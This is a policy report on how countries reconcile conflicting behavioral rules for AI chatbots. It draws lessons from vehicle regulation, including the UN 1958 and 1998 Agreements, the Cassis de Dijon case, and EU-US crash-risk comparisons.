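# Reconciling Countries' Rules for How AI Behaves: What Vehicle Regulation Shows

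## What behavioral rules are and how countries can reconcile them

Companies usually build an AI system once and offer it in many countries, whose governments disagree about what the system may say and do. One government may require a chatbot to remind users that it is a machine. Another may forbid it to discuss certain political subjects, and a third may have no law on either point. Requirements and bans like these are behavioral rules, which govern what a system may, must or must not do in use. They apply to the deployer, which in this report means the company that offers the system to users in one or more countries. This definition is broader than the one in the European Union's AI Act.

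The number of rules is already a problem for deployers. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites datasets of more than 200 US state and federal laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 AI-related standards. The paper describes firms that do not know which frameworks to follow, and firms working across borders that cannot tell whether a state's or province's rules apply to them.

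Vehicle regulators have worked on a version of this problem since the 1950s, because carmakers also design a model once and sell it in many countries. For most of that time, the rules covered how the car was built, and the human driver determined how it behaved on the road. Automated driving systems perform the whole driving task within set conditions, so the product itself now has to comply with traffic law, which differs from country to country.

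### Construction and behavior

The US safety standard for seat belt assemblies is a construction rule. A laboratory can test the belt, and the result holds wherever the car goes. A rule that a car must give way to pedestrians at a crossing is a behavioral rule. Compliance depends on what the car does on the road, and the requirement may change at the border.

Both types of rule apply to chatbots too. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the EU's AI Act while it was still a proposal. The proposal required developers of "high-risk" systems, which could include a chatbot that screens job applicants, to keep records and manage risks. It also required that people know when they are dealing with certain AI systems, including chatbots. A developer can keep records without users noticing, but telling users that they are talking to a chatbot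 changes the conversation itself. The two types can overlap, since a rule about training data concerns construction but may well change what the chatbot says.

### Three kinds of conflict

The mildest conflict between two countries' behavioral rules is a difference in strictness. Suppose one country requires a chatbot to say that it is an AI at the start of each conversation, and another requires the same notice at the start and every hour after that. A chatbot that follows the second rule in both countries complies with both laws, but users in the first country see reminders that their own law doesn't require. Sometimes each country is stricter on a different point. If one requires more frequent notices and the other requires larger type, the deployer has to meet the stricter requirement on each point.

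Other rules differ by place. Cars drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France. A car that always drove on the same side would break the law in one of them, but a car is only in one country at a time, so software that knows its location can follow the local rule.

The hardest conflict is a contradiction, where one country requires what another forbids and both laws apply to the same act. For example, country A might require chatbot companies based there to alert its police whenever a user anywhere threatens violence, while country B forbids companies to pass conversations held in B to a foreign police force. When a user in B makes a threat, a company based in A must break one of the two laws, even if it knows where the user is. The contradiction arises because A's rule covers users in other countries. Driving rules would conflict in the same way if Britain required British cars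 to keep left in France, where the law requires them to keep right. Governments can often remove a contradiction by limiting each rule to users on their own territory, provided the deployer can tell where a user is.

### The available responses

Governments and companies have five main ways to deal with such conflicts:

- A common rule: the countries agree on one rule and each of them applies it.
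- Mutual recognition: each country keeps its own rule but accepts a product because another country has approved it, without testing it again.
- A regional variant: the deployer offers a version that behaves differently in one country or region. The crudest variant is geoblocking, which means switching a function off for users in a given country.
- A strictest-rule policy: the deployer applies the most demanding country's rule everywhere.
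- Withdrawal: the deployer leaves the market, or never enters it.

Common rules and mutual recognition require governments to act. A company can adopt any of the other options alone, and it has the most reason to do so when governments haven't agreed on anything.

Which response works depends on the type of conflict. Following the strictest rule works only when rules differ in strictness, so it cannot settle which side of the road to drive on. Regional variants also work when rules differ by place. Mutual recognition has an important limit for rules about behavior. France can accept a British finding that a car's software drives safely, but it cannot accept the car driving on the left. When two countries' rules truly contradict each other, companies can do little except withdraw from one of the countries, unless the governments change their laws.

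Siegmann and Anderljung asked when a company will sell one compliant product everywhere and when it will split its product or leave. Much depends on the cost of keeping two versions. Selling the compliant version everywhere may be cheaper if a developer would otherwise have to change a fundamental feature early in development and then maintain two sets of technology. If the company already makes a separate product for a market, as they say companies often do for China, it has little reason to apply that market's rules elsewhere. Leaving becomes attractive when the market is small, or when compliance makes the product so much worse or more expensive that customers there stop using it. Siegmann and Anderljung were making predictions about a law that did not yet exist, but their reasoning suggests that many behavioral rules for chatbots will lead companies to make separate versions, because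 a deployer can often add a notice or a refusal late in the process without building a second model.

### Type approval and self-certification

Mutual recognition requires an authority to have made a decision that another country can accept. Vehicle regulation has two systems for showing that a product meets the rules, and only one produces such a decision.

Under type approval, an authority tests and approves a design before the maker may sell it. The United Nations (2016) set out the procedure in the current text of the 1958 Agreement, a treaty under which countries accept one another's vehicle approvals. The authority verifies that a type of vehicle or part conforms to the regulation, and the manufacturer then certifies that every item it puts on the market is identical to the approved one.

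Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and the authority checks afterwards. The United States uses this system for vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, does not certify any vehicle, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). Manufacturers must certify their own vehicles, using "reasonable care", and face civil penalties of up to $27,168 for each violation of the law. NHTSA has run a compliance testing program since 1968.

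Self-certification doesn't produce a certificate that another country can accept, as type approval does. The other country would have to rely on the maker's word and on the first country's willingness to catch and punish makers whose claims are wrong.

### Cassis de Dijon and the need for trust

The best-known statement of mutual recognition came from a dispute about blackcurrant liqueur. In September 1976 the German company Rewe-Zentral asked the German spirits monopoly for permission to import Cassis de Dijon from France. The liqueur contained 15 to 20% alcohol. German law required fruit liqueurs, German or foreign, to contain at least 25%, so the monopoly replied that Rewe could not sell the cassis in Germany. Rewe sued, and a German court referred the case to the European Community's highest court.

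Germany argued that its minimum alcohol content protected health, because weak drinks induce a tolerance for alcohol more easily than strong ones. The Court of Justice (1979) answered that German shops already sold a very wide range of weak drinks and that people generally diluted many of the strong ones. Germany also argued that the high tax on alcohol would let makers of weaker drinks undercut their competitors unfairly. The judges thought a label stating the origin and alcohol content would protect buyers well enough. They found "no valid reason" to keep out drinks that producers had lawfully made and sold in another member state. Countries could still enforce their own rules when these were necessary for purposes such as public health, consumer protection, fair trading or tax supervision.

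This form of recognition is looser than the 1958 Agreement's, because lawful sale in France was enough, without approval from a French authority. The judgment does not contain the term "mutual recognition". Snell (2025), in *Cassis de Dijon and the Principle of Mutual Recognition*, found that the Court first used the term explicitly in 2009.

The judges in 1979 did not ask whether French law protected drinkers as well as German law did. Snell suggests that they did not need to, because a weak liqueur threatened nobody's health. He contrasts the case with a 1986 judgment about woodworking machines, where someone could lose a hand if a machine malfunctioned. French law required machines that protected users from their own mistakes. German machines relied on trained workers to respond correctly when something went wrong. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, argued that France could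 not shut out machines that statistically caused no more accidents than French ones, but it lost. A low accident rate in Germany, where operators had extensive training, did not show that the same machines would be as safe in French workshops, where operators might not have had that training.

The European Commission (2003) later wrote the condition into its guidance, under which a country must admit another country's product if it gives "an equivalent level of protection". The woodworking case shows that a country cannot judge equivalence just by comparing the two legal texts, because part of the protection may lie outside the product. The same could easily be true of chatbots. A country that makes app stores check users' ages may require less of the chatbots themselves. A country without such checks would be unwise to accept those chatbots based on the first country's experience.

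Even in the EU, which has a shared treaty and a court to enforce it, mutual recognition has worked poorly. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/515* (2019), it "does not function as it should". An evaluation from 2014 to 2016 found that businesses barely knew of the offices set up to advise them, and that national authorities rarely reported their refusals as the law required. Snell cites the economist Jacques Pelkmans on the daily obstacles: companies see the text of the national law but may not know the case law that overrides it, and civil servants tend to insist on local rules. Member states have also often preferred a common rule where recognition would have been enough, as with the one they adopted for spirits in 1989, ten years after the liqueur case. Countries that want to recognize one another's chatbot rules would mostly have to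 do so without a common court.

### The lowest common denominator and Vogel's reply

In the Cassis case, Germany also warned the Court of Justice that if every country had to admit any product that was lawful in another, the law of "the least exigent Member State" would in effect govern them all. A single country could then legislate for the whole Community by relaxing its own requirements, perhaps without the others knowing.

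People call this outcome the lowest common denominator, as Germany does, meaning a shared standard set at what the least demanding country accepts. They also use the phrase for nearly the opposite, a product limited everywhere to what every country permits. Suppose one country bans only chatbot jokes about the royal family, a second bans only advice on drinking, and a third bans only talk about elections. A standard set by the least demanding country would allow all three behaviors everywhere (the union of what the countries permit). A product limited to what every country permits would refuse all three everywhere (the intersection), which makes it more restrictive than any one country's law. A deployer that follows the strictest rule on every subject ends up with this product.

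Germany's worry is part of a wider fear of a "race to the bottom", in which countries weaken their rules to attract business. David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued against this view in his 1995 book *Trading Up*, saying that trade can raise standards as well as lower them. His main example was California's strict limits on car emissions. A manufacturer that wants to sell in a large market with strict rules has to meet them. Once it has paid to redesign its product, it loses little if its own government adopts the same rules, and it may gain an advantage over rivals that have not adapted. Exporters can therefore end up supporting stricter rules at home. Vogel called this the California effect. The Brussels effect is a later version of the idea, in which EU rules spread beyond the EU through the choices of companies or other governments.

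Vogel did not claim that standards always rise. Mitchell's review of *Trading Up* describes two political effects that pull in opposite directions. Later evidence is mixed. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a collection of ten essays that grew out of the book, reports some movement toward stricter standards but also continuing differences between countries. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) looked at what US states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. Because they measured overall spending, their result does not refute Vogel's account of car emissions, but it counts against extending that account to environmental policy in general.

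The argument for an upward pull is even harder to extend to chatbots, because it depends on exporters selling much the same product at home and abroad. A deployer that can cheaply run a separate version for the strict market has no particular reason to want the strict rule at home. It is also unclear which rules would count as an improvement. Nearly everyone agrees that less exhaust is better, but a strict rule about what a chatbot may say on politics can look like protection to one government and censorship to another.

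## The 1958 Agreement: one approval accepted in many countries

Under the 1958 Agreement, a manufacturer needs only one country's approval for a vehicle part to sell it in every other country that applies the same regulation. European governments wanted vehicles to cross their borders more easily, but each country's separate tests made this harder, according to *World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations* (2019), an official guide to the system from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE dates from 1947, when its first task was to help rebuild the continent, and it gave East and West a place to negotiate during the Cold War.

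### How the agreement grew

UNECE's working party on vehicle rules, known as WP.29, is older than the agreement. It began in 1952, according to a timeline in *Vehicle technologies to enhance road safety* (2013) by Erario, an Italian transport official who chaired one of the working party's expert groups. WP.29 became the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations in 2000, and it still administers the agreement.

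The original treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Uniform Conditions of Approval* (1959), committed its members to little. Any two parties could draft a regulation, which then applied only to the parties that accepted it. The treaty took effect in June 1959, after France signed it and Sweden acceded to it. Hungary joined in 1960 and the Soviet Union in 1986.

A revision in 1995 opened the agreement to regional bodies, and the EU joined in January 1998. Japan followed in September but accepted only five of the hundred or so existing regulations, according to United Nations treaty records. The five covered reflectors, position and stop lamps, front fog lamps, horns and car brakes. Australia (2000), South Korea (2004), Thailand (2006) and Viet Nam (2023) joined without accepting any. So did Cambodia in February 2026, according to its accession notice (United Nations,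 *Cambodia*, 2026). Every party can vote on new regulations, so these countries gained a say in the rules before they had any duty to recognize foreign approvals. That probably made joining much easier. The agreement now has about 60 parties.

Some countries outside the agreement use its rules too. The Ghana Standards Authority's *GS 4112* (2019) is an identical copy of a 2010 UN text on headlamps, with an instruction to read "this Ghana Standard" wherever the original has "this UNECE Regulation". Copying gives Ghana the same technical rule but no vote on changes, and no other country has to accept a Ghanaian approval.

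### A headlamp from test to sale

Belgium, France and Sweden proposed UN Regulation No. 1, on headlamps, which took effect in August 1960, according to United Nations records. A low beam has to light the road well without dazzling oncoming drivers. Daniel Stern, who writes about vehicle lighting, recounts that European low beams had a flat upper edge until the mid-1950s. Comparisons then showed that the American headlamp lit the near side of the road much further ahead, but with more glare than Europeans would accept. Europeans responded with a beam whose upper edge stays flat on the side of oncoming traffic and rises at 15 degrees toward the near side.

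People drive on the right in France and on the left in Britain, so cars in the two countries need mirror-image headlight beams, but both countries apply Regulation No. 1. A common rule can allow for a difference like this if its drafters know about it in advance.

Suppose a company wants to sell a new headlamp in New Zealand and applies for approval in the Netherlands. Both countries apply Regulation No. 1. Under the current United Nations text, the process works like this:

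1. The company files a single application, in one country only, with drawings, a technical description and sample lamps.
2. The Dutch authority checks that the company has the means to keep producing lamps that match the approved design.
3. A laboratory designated by the authority carries out or supervises the tests. It has to follow the methods in the regulation and test the version of the lamp likely to perform worst. The contents list in Lexaris' *Regulation No 1 of the Economic Commission for Europe* includes sections on illumination and on the discomfort that the beam causes.
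4. If the lamp passes, the authority issues an approval number, and the company marks its lamps accordingly. The mark includes "E4", the code for the Netherlands.
5. New Zealand has to let the lamp onto its market "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking".

If the company later changes the lamp, it has to tell the Dutch authority, which decides whether to amend the approval, run more tests or require a new approval.

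Recognition under the 1958 Agreement differs from recognition in the Cassis de Dijon case, where Germany had to accept a drink made under French rules. New Zealand and the Netherlands apply the same rule to headlamps, so New Zealand only has to trust the Dutch test and doesn't have to decide whether Dutch law protects drivers as well as New Zealand law does.

### When an approved product is faulty

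The sample that passed the test may be better than the lamps that leave the factory a year later. The granting authority therefore has to review the manufacturer's production controls at least once every three years, and its inspectors can pick samples at random. The laboratories must also be assessed periodically and be free from the influence of interested parties. Some regulations, however, allow a manufacturer to act as its own test laboratory if it has accreditation.

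If New Zealand finds that the lamps dazzle more than the regulation allows, it notifies the Dutch authority. The Netherlands has to get the problem fixed and immediately inform all the other parties, which may ban the lamps from sale in the meantime. If the lamps still don't comply after three months, the Netherlands has to suspend or withdraw the approval. It can take up to three months longer unless another country that applies the regulation objects. The original treaty had no such deadline, and it let a receiving country ban a faulty product only when road safety might be at risk.

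Schedule 6 of the agreement covers disagreements between authorities about what a regulation means. An authority that needs to make a significant interpretation before granting an approval has to consult the other authorities and give them 14 days to reply. If two countries disagree about an existing approval, they first try to settle it between themselves. If they can't, the dispute goes to a WP.29 expert group, which looks for a unanimous answer where possible. When the existing text can't settle the matter, the group proposes an amendment.

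Article 10 also provides for binding arbitration, but only for disputes about the agreement itself, and a party can opt out when it joins. The EU, Russia, South Korea, Malaysia, Thailand and others have opted out. The system therefore works with very little judicial enforcement, whereas mutual recognition inside the EU has struggled even with a court to enforce it. The shared technical text probably explains much of the difference, because it leaves the authorities less to argue about.

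### How countries make a regulation

WP.29's six expert groups, one of which deals with lighting, do most of the work. Industry is closely involved. GTB, a body whose members include manufacturers, test laboratories and academics, prepares proposals for the lighting regulations, according to *International Automotive Lighting and Light-signalling Expert Group*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. WP.29 discusses the finished draft and passes it to a committee of all the contracting parties.

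Each country has one vote in the committee. At least half of the parties must take part, and a new regulation needs four-fifths of the votes cast. The UN Secretary-General then notifies all the parties, and the regulation is adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. A government that does nothing therefore counts as agreeing. For example, the United Nations (2026) sent out a draft regulation on automated driving on July 30, 2026, and governments have until the end of January 2027 to object.

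The process can handle a lot of rules. At its March 2026 session alone, WP.29 adopted five new regulations and amendments to 21 existing ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026).

The EU has great weight in these votes because it can cast the votes of its 27 member states together. It settles its position beforehand, as it did for the June 2026 proposals in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2025, since updated) reports that 35 of the 62 parties took part in one vote in March 2026. With that turnout, a new regulation would need 28 votes, so the EU could block it alone but would need one more country to pass it. Under the two-thirds majority that applied before 2017, 24 votes would have been enough, so the EU could have passed it alone.

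The voting rules have changed a good deal since 1958. The middle column below comes from UNECE's *Agreement concerning the Adoption of Uniform Technical Prescriptions for Wheeled Vehicles* (1995).

| | Original treaty | 1995 revision | 2017 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support needed for a new regulation | Two parties | Two-thirds of votes | Four-fifths of votes |
| Objections that stop a new regulation | No number; it applied only to parties that accepted it | More than one-third of parties | More than one-fifth of parties |
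| Objections that stop an amendment | One, from a party applying the regulation | More than one-third of parties applying it | More than one-fifth of parties applying it |
| Effect of an adopted amendment | Applied to all parties applying the regulation | Did not bind parties that objected | Binds all parties applying the regulation |

The 2017 revision made regulations harder to adopt. It also ended a party's right to keep applying a regulation while rejecting an amendment to it.

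### Declining a regulation

A country can still reject a whole regulation, either when it joins the agreement or when the regulation is new. It can also stop applying a regulation later by giving a year's notice, but it must keep accepting approvals under that regulation during the year. A country that doesn't apply a regulation has no duty to accept approvals under it, although it must still accept approvals under the regulations it does apply. If it issued approvals under a regulation it later stopped applying, it must keep supervising production of those products.

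A country that applies a regulation has to accept products approved under the latest version, even if its own law is stricter. It may keep its national rule, but only as an alternative that manufacturers can choose. It also can't opt out of a single paragraph it dislikes, because the agreement doesn't allow such reservations. Some regulations contain special provisions for local differences, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Revision 3 of the 1958 Agreement* (2014) notes, but the drafters have to agree on these in advance.

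Australia uses the agreement in an unusual way. It had long borrowed the UN's technical rules. For example, the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 46/00 Headlamps Amendment 1* (2007) reproduces a UN headlamp regulation. But it began to apply UN regulations under the treaty only in December 2024, almost 25 years after it joined. The Australian Government's *Guide to vehicle type approvals* (2025) lists nearly 80 that it was applying by October 2025. Australia issues no approvals under the agreement, as its representative mentioned at a January 2026 meeting covered in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), and only accepts those granted by other countries. This saves it the work of granting UN approvals, but it has to rely on foreign authorities to do the testing well.

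### Do standards rise or fall?

Countries can move to a new version of a regulation at different speeds. Suppose WP.29 tightens the limit on headlamp glare. A country whose manufacturers aren't ready can go on approving lamps under the old version. After a transition period, other countries can refuse those lamps. Every country that applies the regulation must accept lamps approved under the latest version, so a manufacturer that wants to export has a good reason to meet the newer standard. This resembles Vogel's California effect, except that the incentive comes from the treaty and doesn't depend on one large market.

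UN Regulation No. 0 extends the same idea to whole cars. Until it took effect in July 2018, countries recognized approvals only for individual parts and systems, such as lamps or brakes. An authority can now approve a complete passenger car at one of two levels. Countries that apply Regulation No. 0 must accept an approval at the "universal" level, which covers the full list of technical requirements. They can choose whether to accept one at the "limited" level, which covers less. This lets a country take part before it is ready for the full list, and other countries don't have to accept its lower standard.

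The agreement can also hold standards down. A country with a stricter rule has to admit products that meet only the UN regulation or stop applying that regulation altogether. Britain had this problem with motorcycle helmets. When the EU joined in 1998, it declared that the UN helmet regulation would not apply in Britain until July 2000 or until the UN standard was at least as high as the British one, whichever came first. Countries that want a stricter UN rule also need four-fifths of the votes, so a fairly small minority can delay it.

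Weak enforcement may be a bigger danger. A manufacturer can apply to any authority that grants approvals under the regulation, so it has an incentive to find a lenient one. During the talks on the 2017 revision, Germany wanted stricter approval procedures because of recent cases of non-compliant vehicles and approvals. According to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, it had to support the existing draft anyway because a majority of EU states favored it. The 2017 text added detailed rules for laboratories and deadlines for dealing with faulty products. But authorities used to send one another monthly lists of refused or withdrawn approvals, and now they have to send them only on request.

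The version rules seem more likely to raise standards than to lower them, at least for manufacturers that export. They do less for people in countries that still approve products for their own market under an old version. We also can't infer from the treaty's incentives how much safer cars became.

### Exemptions for new technology

A detailed regulation can also keep out a good invention that its drafters didn't foresee. Schedule 7 lets a country approve a product that breaks a requirement because it uses new technology, if tests show that it is at least as safe and clean as the requirement demands. At first the approval is provisional and covers only that country's territory, though others may choose to accept it. The country then asks the committee for permission to issue a full exemption, which needs a four-fifths vote. If the vote passes, the other parties have one month to object, and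 the exemption is blocked if more than one-fifth of them do. Otherwise, every country applying the regulation has to accept the exemption unless it has formally declined. Any time limit on the exemption must be at least three years.

A manufacturer can therefore start selling in one country while the others examine the evidence. The procedure is still slower than ordinary recognition, because the other governments have to judge for themselves whether the product is safe enough.

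### Why recognition worked

Headlamps suit this system well because a laboratory can measure the beam. Every UN regulation must include test methods for its performance requirements, so the Dutch and New Zealand authorities can check the same lamp in the same way. The result also holds in both countries, because a lamp that dazzles drivers in one will dazzle them in the other. The safety of the German woodworking machines, by contrast, depended partly on the workers' training.

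The receiving country also knows who is responsible. The E-number on the lamp identifies the country that approved it, and that country has to act when someone reports a fault. If it doesn't, the others can keep the lamp off their markets.

Finally, the product stays the same, because every lamp sold has to match the approved type. If lamps could change after approval, the test results would soon no longer apply to the ones on sale.

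The first of these conditions has already begun to weaken. In March 2026 the parties voted 35 to 0 to update the standards for organizations that audit manufacturers. According to the meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, UN regulations increasingly require audits of a company's processes. Two laboratories measuring the same headlamp should get nearly the same result, but two auditors could easily disagree about whether a company manages safety well. The more an approval depends on such judgments, the more the receiving country has to trust the authority that made them.

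## The United States and Europe: two certification systems side by side

The United States has never joined the 1958 Agreement. A company that sells its headlamp in New Zealand with a Dutch approval can't use that approval to sell the lamp in the United States. It has to certify that the lamp meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA writes and enforces. These standards set minimum requirements for lamps, mirrors, brakes, seat belts and much else.

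### Why the United States stayed outside

Self-certification is probably the main reason, since no American authority issues approvals. If the United States applied the UN headlamp regulation, it would have to admit lamps that the Dutch authority had approved, but American lamp makers would still need a foreign authority's approval to sell in Europe.

The United States could have joined despite this difference. Australia accepts approvals without issuing them, and several countries joined without applying any regulations. The voting rules may also have discouraged the United States. It would have one vote against the EU's 27, and since 2017 it would have had to accept amendments it opposed or give up the whole regulation.

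### One model, two versions

Carmakers that sell a model in both the United States and Europe make two versions of some parts because the rules differ. American and European headlamps have differently shaped beams. American rules allow red turn signals at the rear, while UN rules require amber ones. Restraints may also need to be engineered separately, because American crash tests include dummies without seat belts and the UN tests use belted ones.

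Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues (2018) say in *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* that testing a model under both systems and adapting the design to each is expensive, but they give no figure. The cost per car must depend heavily on sales. A company can easily spread the cost of a second headlamp design over a million cars, but not over two thousand, so it may never export models that would sell in small numbers across the Atlantic.

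### The 1998 Agreement: common rules without recognition

The United States did join a later treaty, the United Nations' *Agreement concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998). It has been in force since August 2000, according to United Nations treaty records. The European Commission (1999) called it the "Parallel Agreement", because it operates alongside the 1958 treaty. It works with either system of certification and gives every party a veto:

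1. A party proposes a global technical regulation. It can build on UN regulations or on national rules in a list called the Compendium of Candidates, or it can propose a rule on a subject that neither covers.
2. A group of experts studies the proposal. It reviews the existing rules or, for a new subject, the benefits, costs and technical feasibility. The draft has to include a test method.
3. The parties vote. The regulation passes only by consensus, which means that no party present and voting objects. An abstention doesn't block it. A party that objects has 60 days to explain why in writing, or its vote counts as a vote in favor.
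4. The regulation enters the Global Registry on the day of the vote. It doesn't yet bind any manufacturer.
5. Each party that voted in favor must put the regulation through its own lawmaking process and try to reach a decision quickly.
6. A party that adopts the regulation gives notice of the date from which it will apply. A party that declines has to give its reasons in writing. One that hasn't decided after a year must report on its progress every year until it does.

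For example, the parties passed a global regulation on automated driving on June 24, 2026. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for it, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026). Only the 12 that voted for it now have to begin a domestic process.

The duty to begin a process is much weaker than the duties under the 1958 Agreement. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for public comments before the June vote, NHTSA expected countries to adopt "parts or all" of the regulation into their own rules. A country that applies a regulation under the 1958 Agreement can't adopt only parts of it.

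The treaty also lets a global regulation contain alternative levels of stringency, with suitable tests, where certain countries need them, "in particular developing countries". A country that adopts such a regulation must state which level it has chosen. The preamble recognizes the right of national and subnational authorities to keep stricter rules, so California doesn't have to weaken its standards if the federal government agrees to a weaker global one.

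These provisions reduce the risk that the least demanding country will set the standard for everyone. When any party can veto a text, the others may have to weaken it until the most reluctant party accepts it. Alternative levels let the others offer that party a lower requirement and keep a higher one for themselves. The drawback is that two countries can adopt the same regulation and still set different requirements for cars.

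The process can also be very slow. The parties established Global Technical Regulation No. 9, on protecting pedestrians, in 2008. NHTSA did not propose bringing it into American law until September 2024, according to *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels group that campaigns for safer roads.

The 1998 Agreement doesn't oblige countries to accept another country's approval or a foreign manufacturer's certification. If the United States and the EU adopted the same headlamp rule, a company could sell one lamp in both markets, but it would still need approval in the EU and have to certify the lamp itself in the United States.

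### The transatlantic trade talks

In 2013 the EU and the United States began negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a broad trade agreement. For cars, the negotiators could have tried to agree on each rule separately, which would have taken years. The alternative was mutual recognition, which the two sides already used to some degree for aviation, as Flannagan and colleagues point out.

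Recognition would have required evidence that the two sets of standards protected people about equally well. The European Commission published two test cases, one on seat-belt anchorages and one on lighting and mirrors. The safety group ETSC complained in *TTIP and Vehicle Safety* that the Commission released both only after American trade officials had discussed them. ETSC concluded from its own analysis that the standards were not equivalent. The TTIP talks ended without an agreement.

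### Comparing crash risk

The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group, also wanted evidence, so it paid the University of Michigan and research institutes in Sweden, France and Britain to compare the cars' records in real crashes. *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2015) reports the results, and the 2018 article is a peer-reviewed version of the main analysis.

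Europeans and Americans drive on different roads and have different crashes, so a simple comparison of injury rates would have been misleading. The researchers tried to separate the effect of the car from the effects of these differences. They collected detailed crash records from the United States, Britain, France and Germany, along with a smaller European dataset. They kept crashes that injured at least one person and badly damaged a vehicle, and looked at front-seat occupants aged 13 or older in cars from model year 2003 onward.

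They then built one statistical model for American-regulated cars and another for EU-regulated cars. Each model estimates the probability *p* that an occupant suffers a serious or fatal injury:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *z* is a weighted sum of facts about the crash and the person, such as the change in speed, the direction of impact, the occupant's age and whether they wore a seat belt. The weights come from the crash records and differ between the two models. One pair of models covered front and side crashes, and another covered rollovers.

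Finally, the researchers applied both models to the same sets of crashes to estimate what would have happened if, for example, the people in the American crashes had been in EU cars.

| Crashes | Average risk in US cars | Average risk in EU cars | Difference, EU minus US, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front and side, US | 3.5% | 2.3% | −1.2 (−5.1 to 2.7) |
| Front and side, EU | 6.5% | 5.2% | −1.3 (−8.4 to 5.9) |
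| Rollover, US | 7.1% | 12.8% | 5.7 (−6.4 to 17.9) |
| Rollover, EU | 6.7% | 10.3% | 3.6 (−5.5 to 12.8) |

EU cars did better in front and side crashes, and American cars did better in rollovers. The pattern was the same in crashes on both continents, which makes it less likely that local conditions explain the result. But the intervals are wide and all include zero.

The cars may still have differed in safety, because uncertain data can hide a real difference. The 2015 report therefore included two other tests. The first rejected the hypothesis that the American and EU models were identical, both for front and side crashes and for rollovers. The second compared how well the data fitted various possible differences in risk with how well they fitted no difference. For American front and side crashes, the strongest evidence was for a risk 0.4 to 1.8 points lower in EU cars. For rollovers, the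 evidence strongly favored American cars.

To show how governments might define "essentially equivalent", the researchers also counted a difference of up to two percentage points in either direction as equivalent. The probability that the true difference fell within that range was 59% for American front and side crashes but only 17% for American rollovers. They stressed that the two-point limit was arbitrary and that negotiators would have to decide how much difference to tolerate. That choice is political, although better data would make the probabilities more precise.

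Crash records can't prove that regulation caused the differences. Buyers in one region may have chosen safer cars than the law required, or carmakers may have designed for consumer safety ratings, which also differ between the regions. Americans also drive many more SUVs and pickups. The cars in the study are now old, and the EU has since begun requiring features such as automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance.

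The 2015 report also looked at equipment that helps drivers avoid crashes. To compare headlamps, the researchers counted pedestrian deaths at the same clock hour before and after the autumn clock change, when the light changes but people's routines mostly don't. The ratio of deaths in the dark to deaths in the light was about a third lower in the United States than in eight EU countries. American headlamps may light pedestrians better, which would fit their longer reach in the comparisons of the 1950s. But the estimate was too uncertain to rule out that the two kinds of headlamp perform equally well, and the comparison left out glare, the reason Europeans had rejected the American beam.

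American rules require a flat mirror on the driver's side, while EU rules allow a curved one. The share of lane-change crashes on the driver's side was higher in the United States, which suggests that curved mirrors work better. But the usable European data came only from Portugal and Britain, where drivers may overtake differently than Americans do.

### Equal on average, different in each crash

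Suppose negotiators decided to compare only the overall risk to people inside the cars. The answer would depend on how common each type of crash was. On the study's best estimates for American crashes, EU cars reduce the risk by 1.2 points in front and side crashes and raise it by 5.7 points in rollovers. If *r* is the share of cases that are rollovers, the overall difference is:

−1.2 × (1 − *r*) + 5.7 × *r*

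This is zero when *r* is about 17%. With that mix, the two groups of cars would be equally safe overall, even though people in rollovers would be considerably worse off in EU cars and people in other crashes would be better off. The same calculation for European crashes gives a break-even point of about 27%, so a pair of cars could be equally safe overall on one continent and not on the other.

The study's average also covers only injuries to people inside the vehicles, because the researchers didn't have enough data on how badly the cars injured pedestrians and cyclists. A country could accept that foreign cars protect their occupants equally well and still have good reason to worry about everyone outside them.

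### The pledges of 2025

The United States and the European Union returned to the idea of recognition in August 2025, as part of a tariff deal. In the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), they wrote that they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars. In the same paragraph they "commit" to working on trade barriers in general, so the weaker "intend" for cars looks deliberate. Digital Journal described the statement as non-binding. The statement doesn't specify which standards the pledge covers or how either side would check compliance.

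Japan and South Korea made related commitments in their trade deals with the United States in 2025. Japan agreed to admit American-made passenger cars with American safety certification without additional testing. South Korea already admitted up to 50,000 cars a year from each manufacturer if they met American standards, and it agreed to remove the limit. The United States didn't promise in return to accept cars built to Japanese or Korean standards. Japan and South Korea also have to rely on NHTSA to catch false certifications.

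The EU pledge had not become a working arrangement by spring 2026. A Commission spokesperson told the trade publication WardsAuto that the EU would change its approval systems once the two sides had agreed on recognition. In May, the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a political agreement on carrying out the deal, but the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on implementation of EU-US trade deal* (2026) describes only two regulations on tariffs and market access for farm products and seafood.

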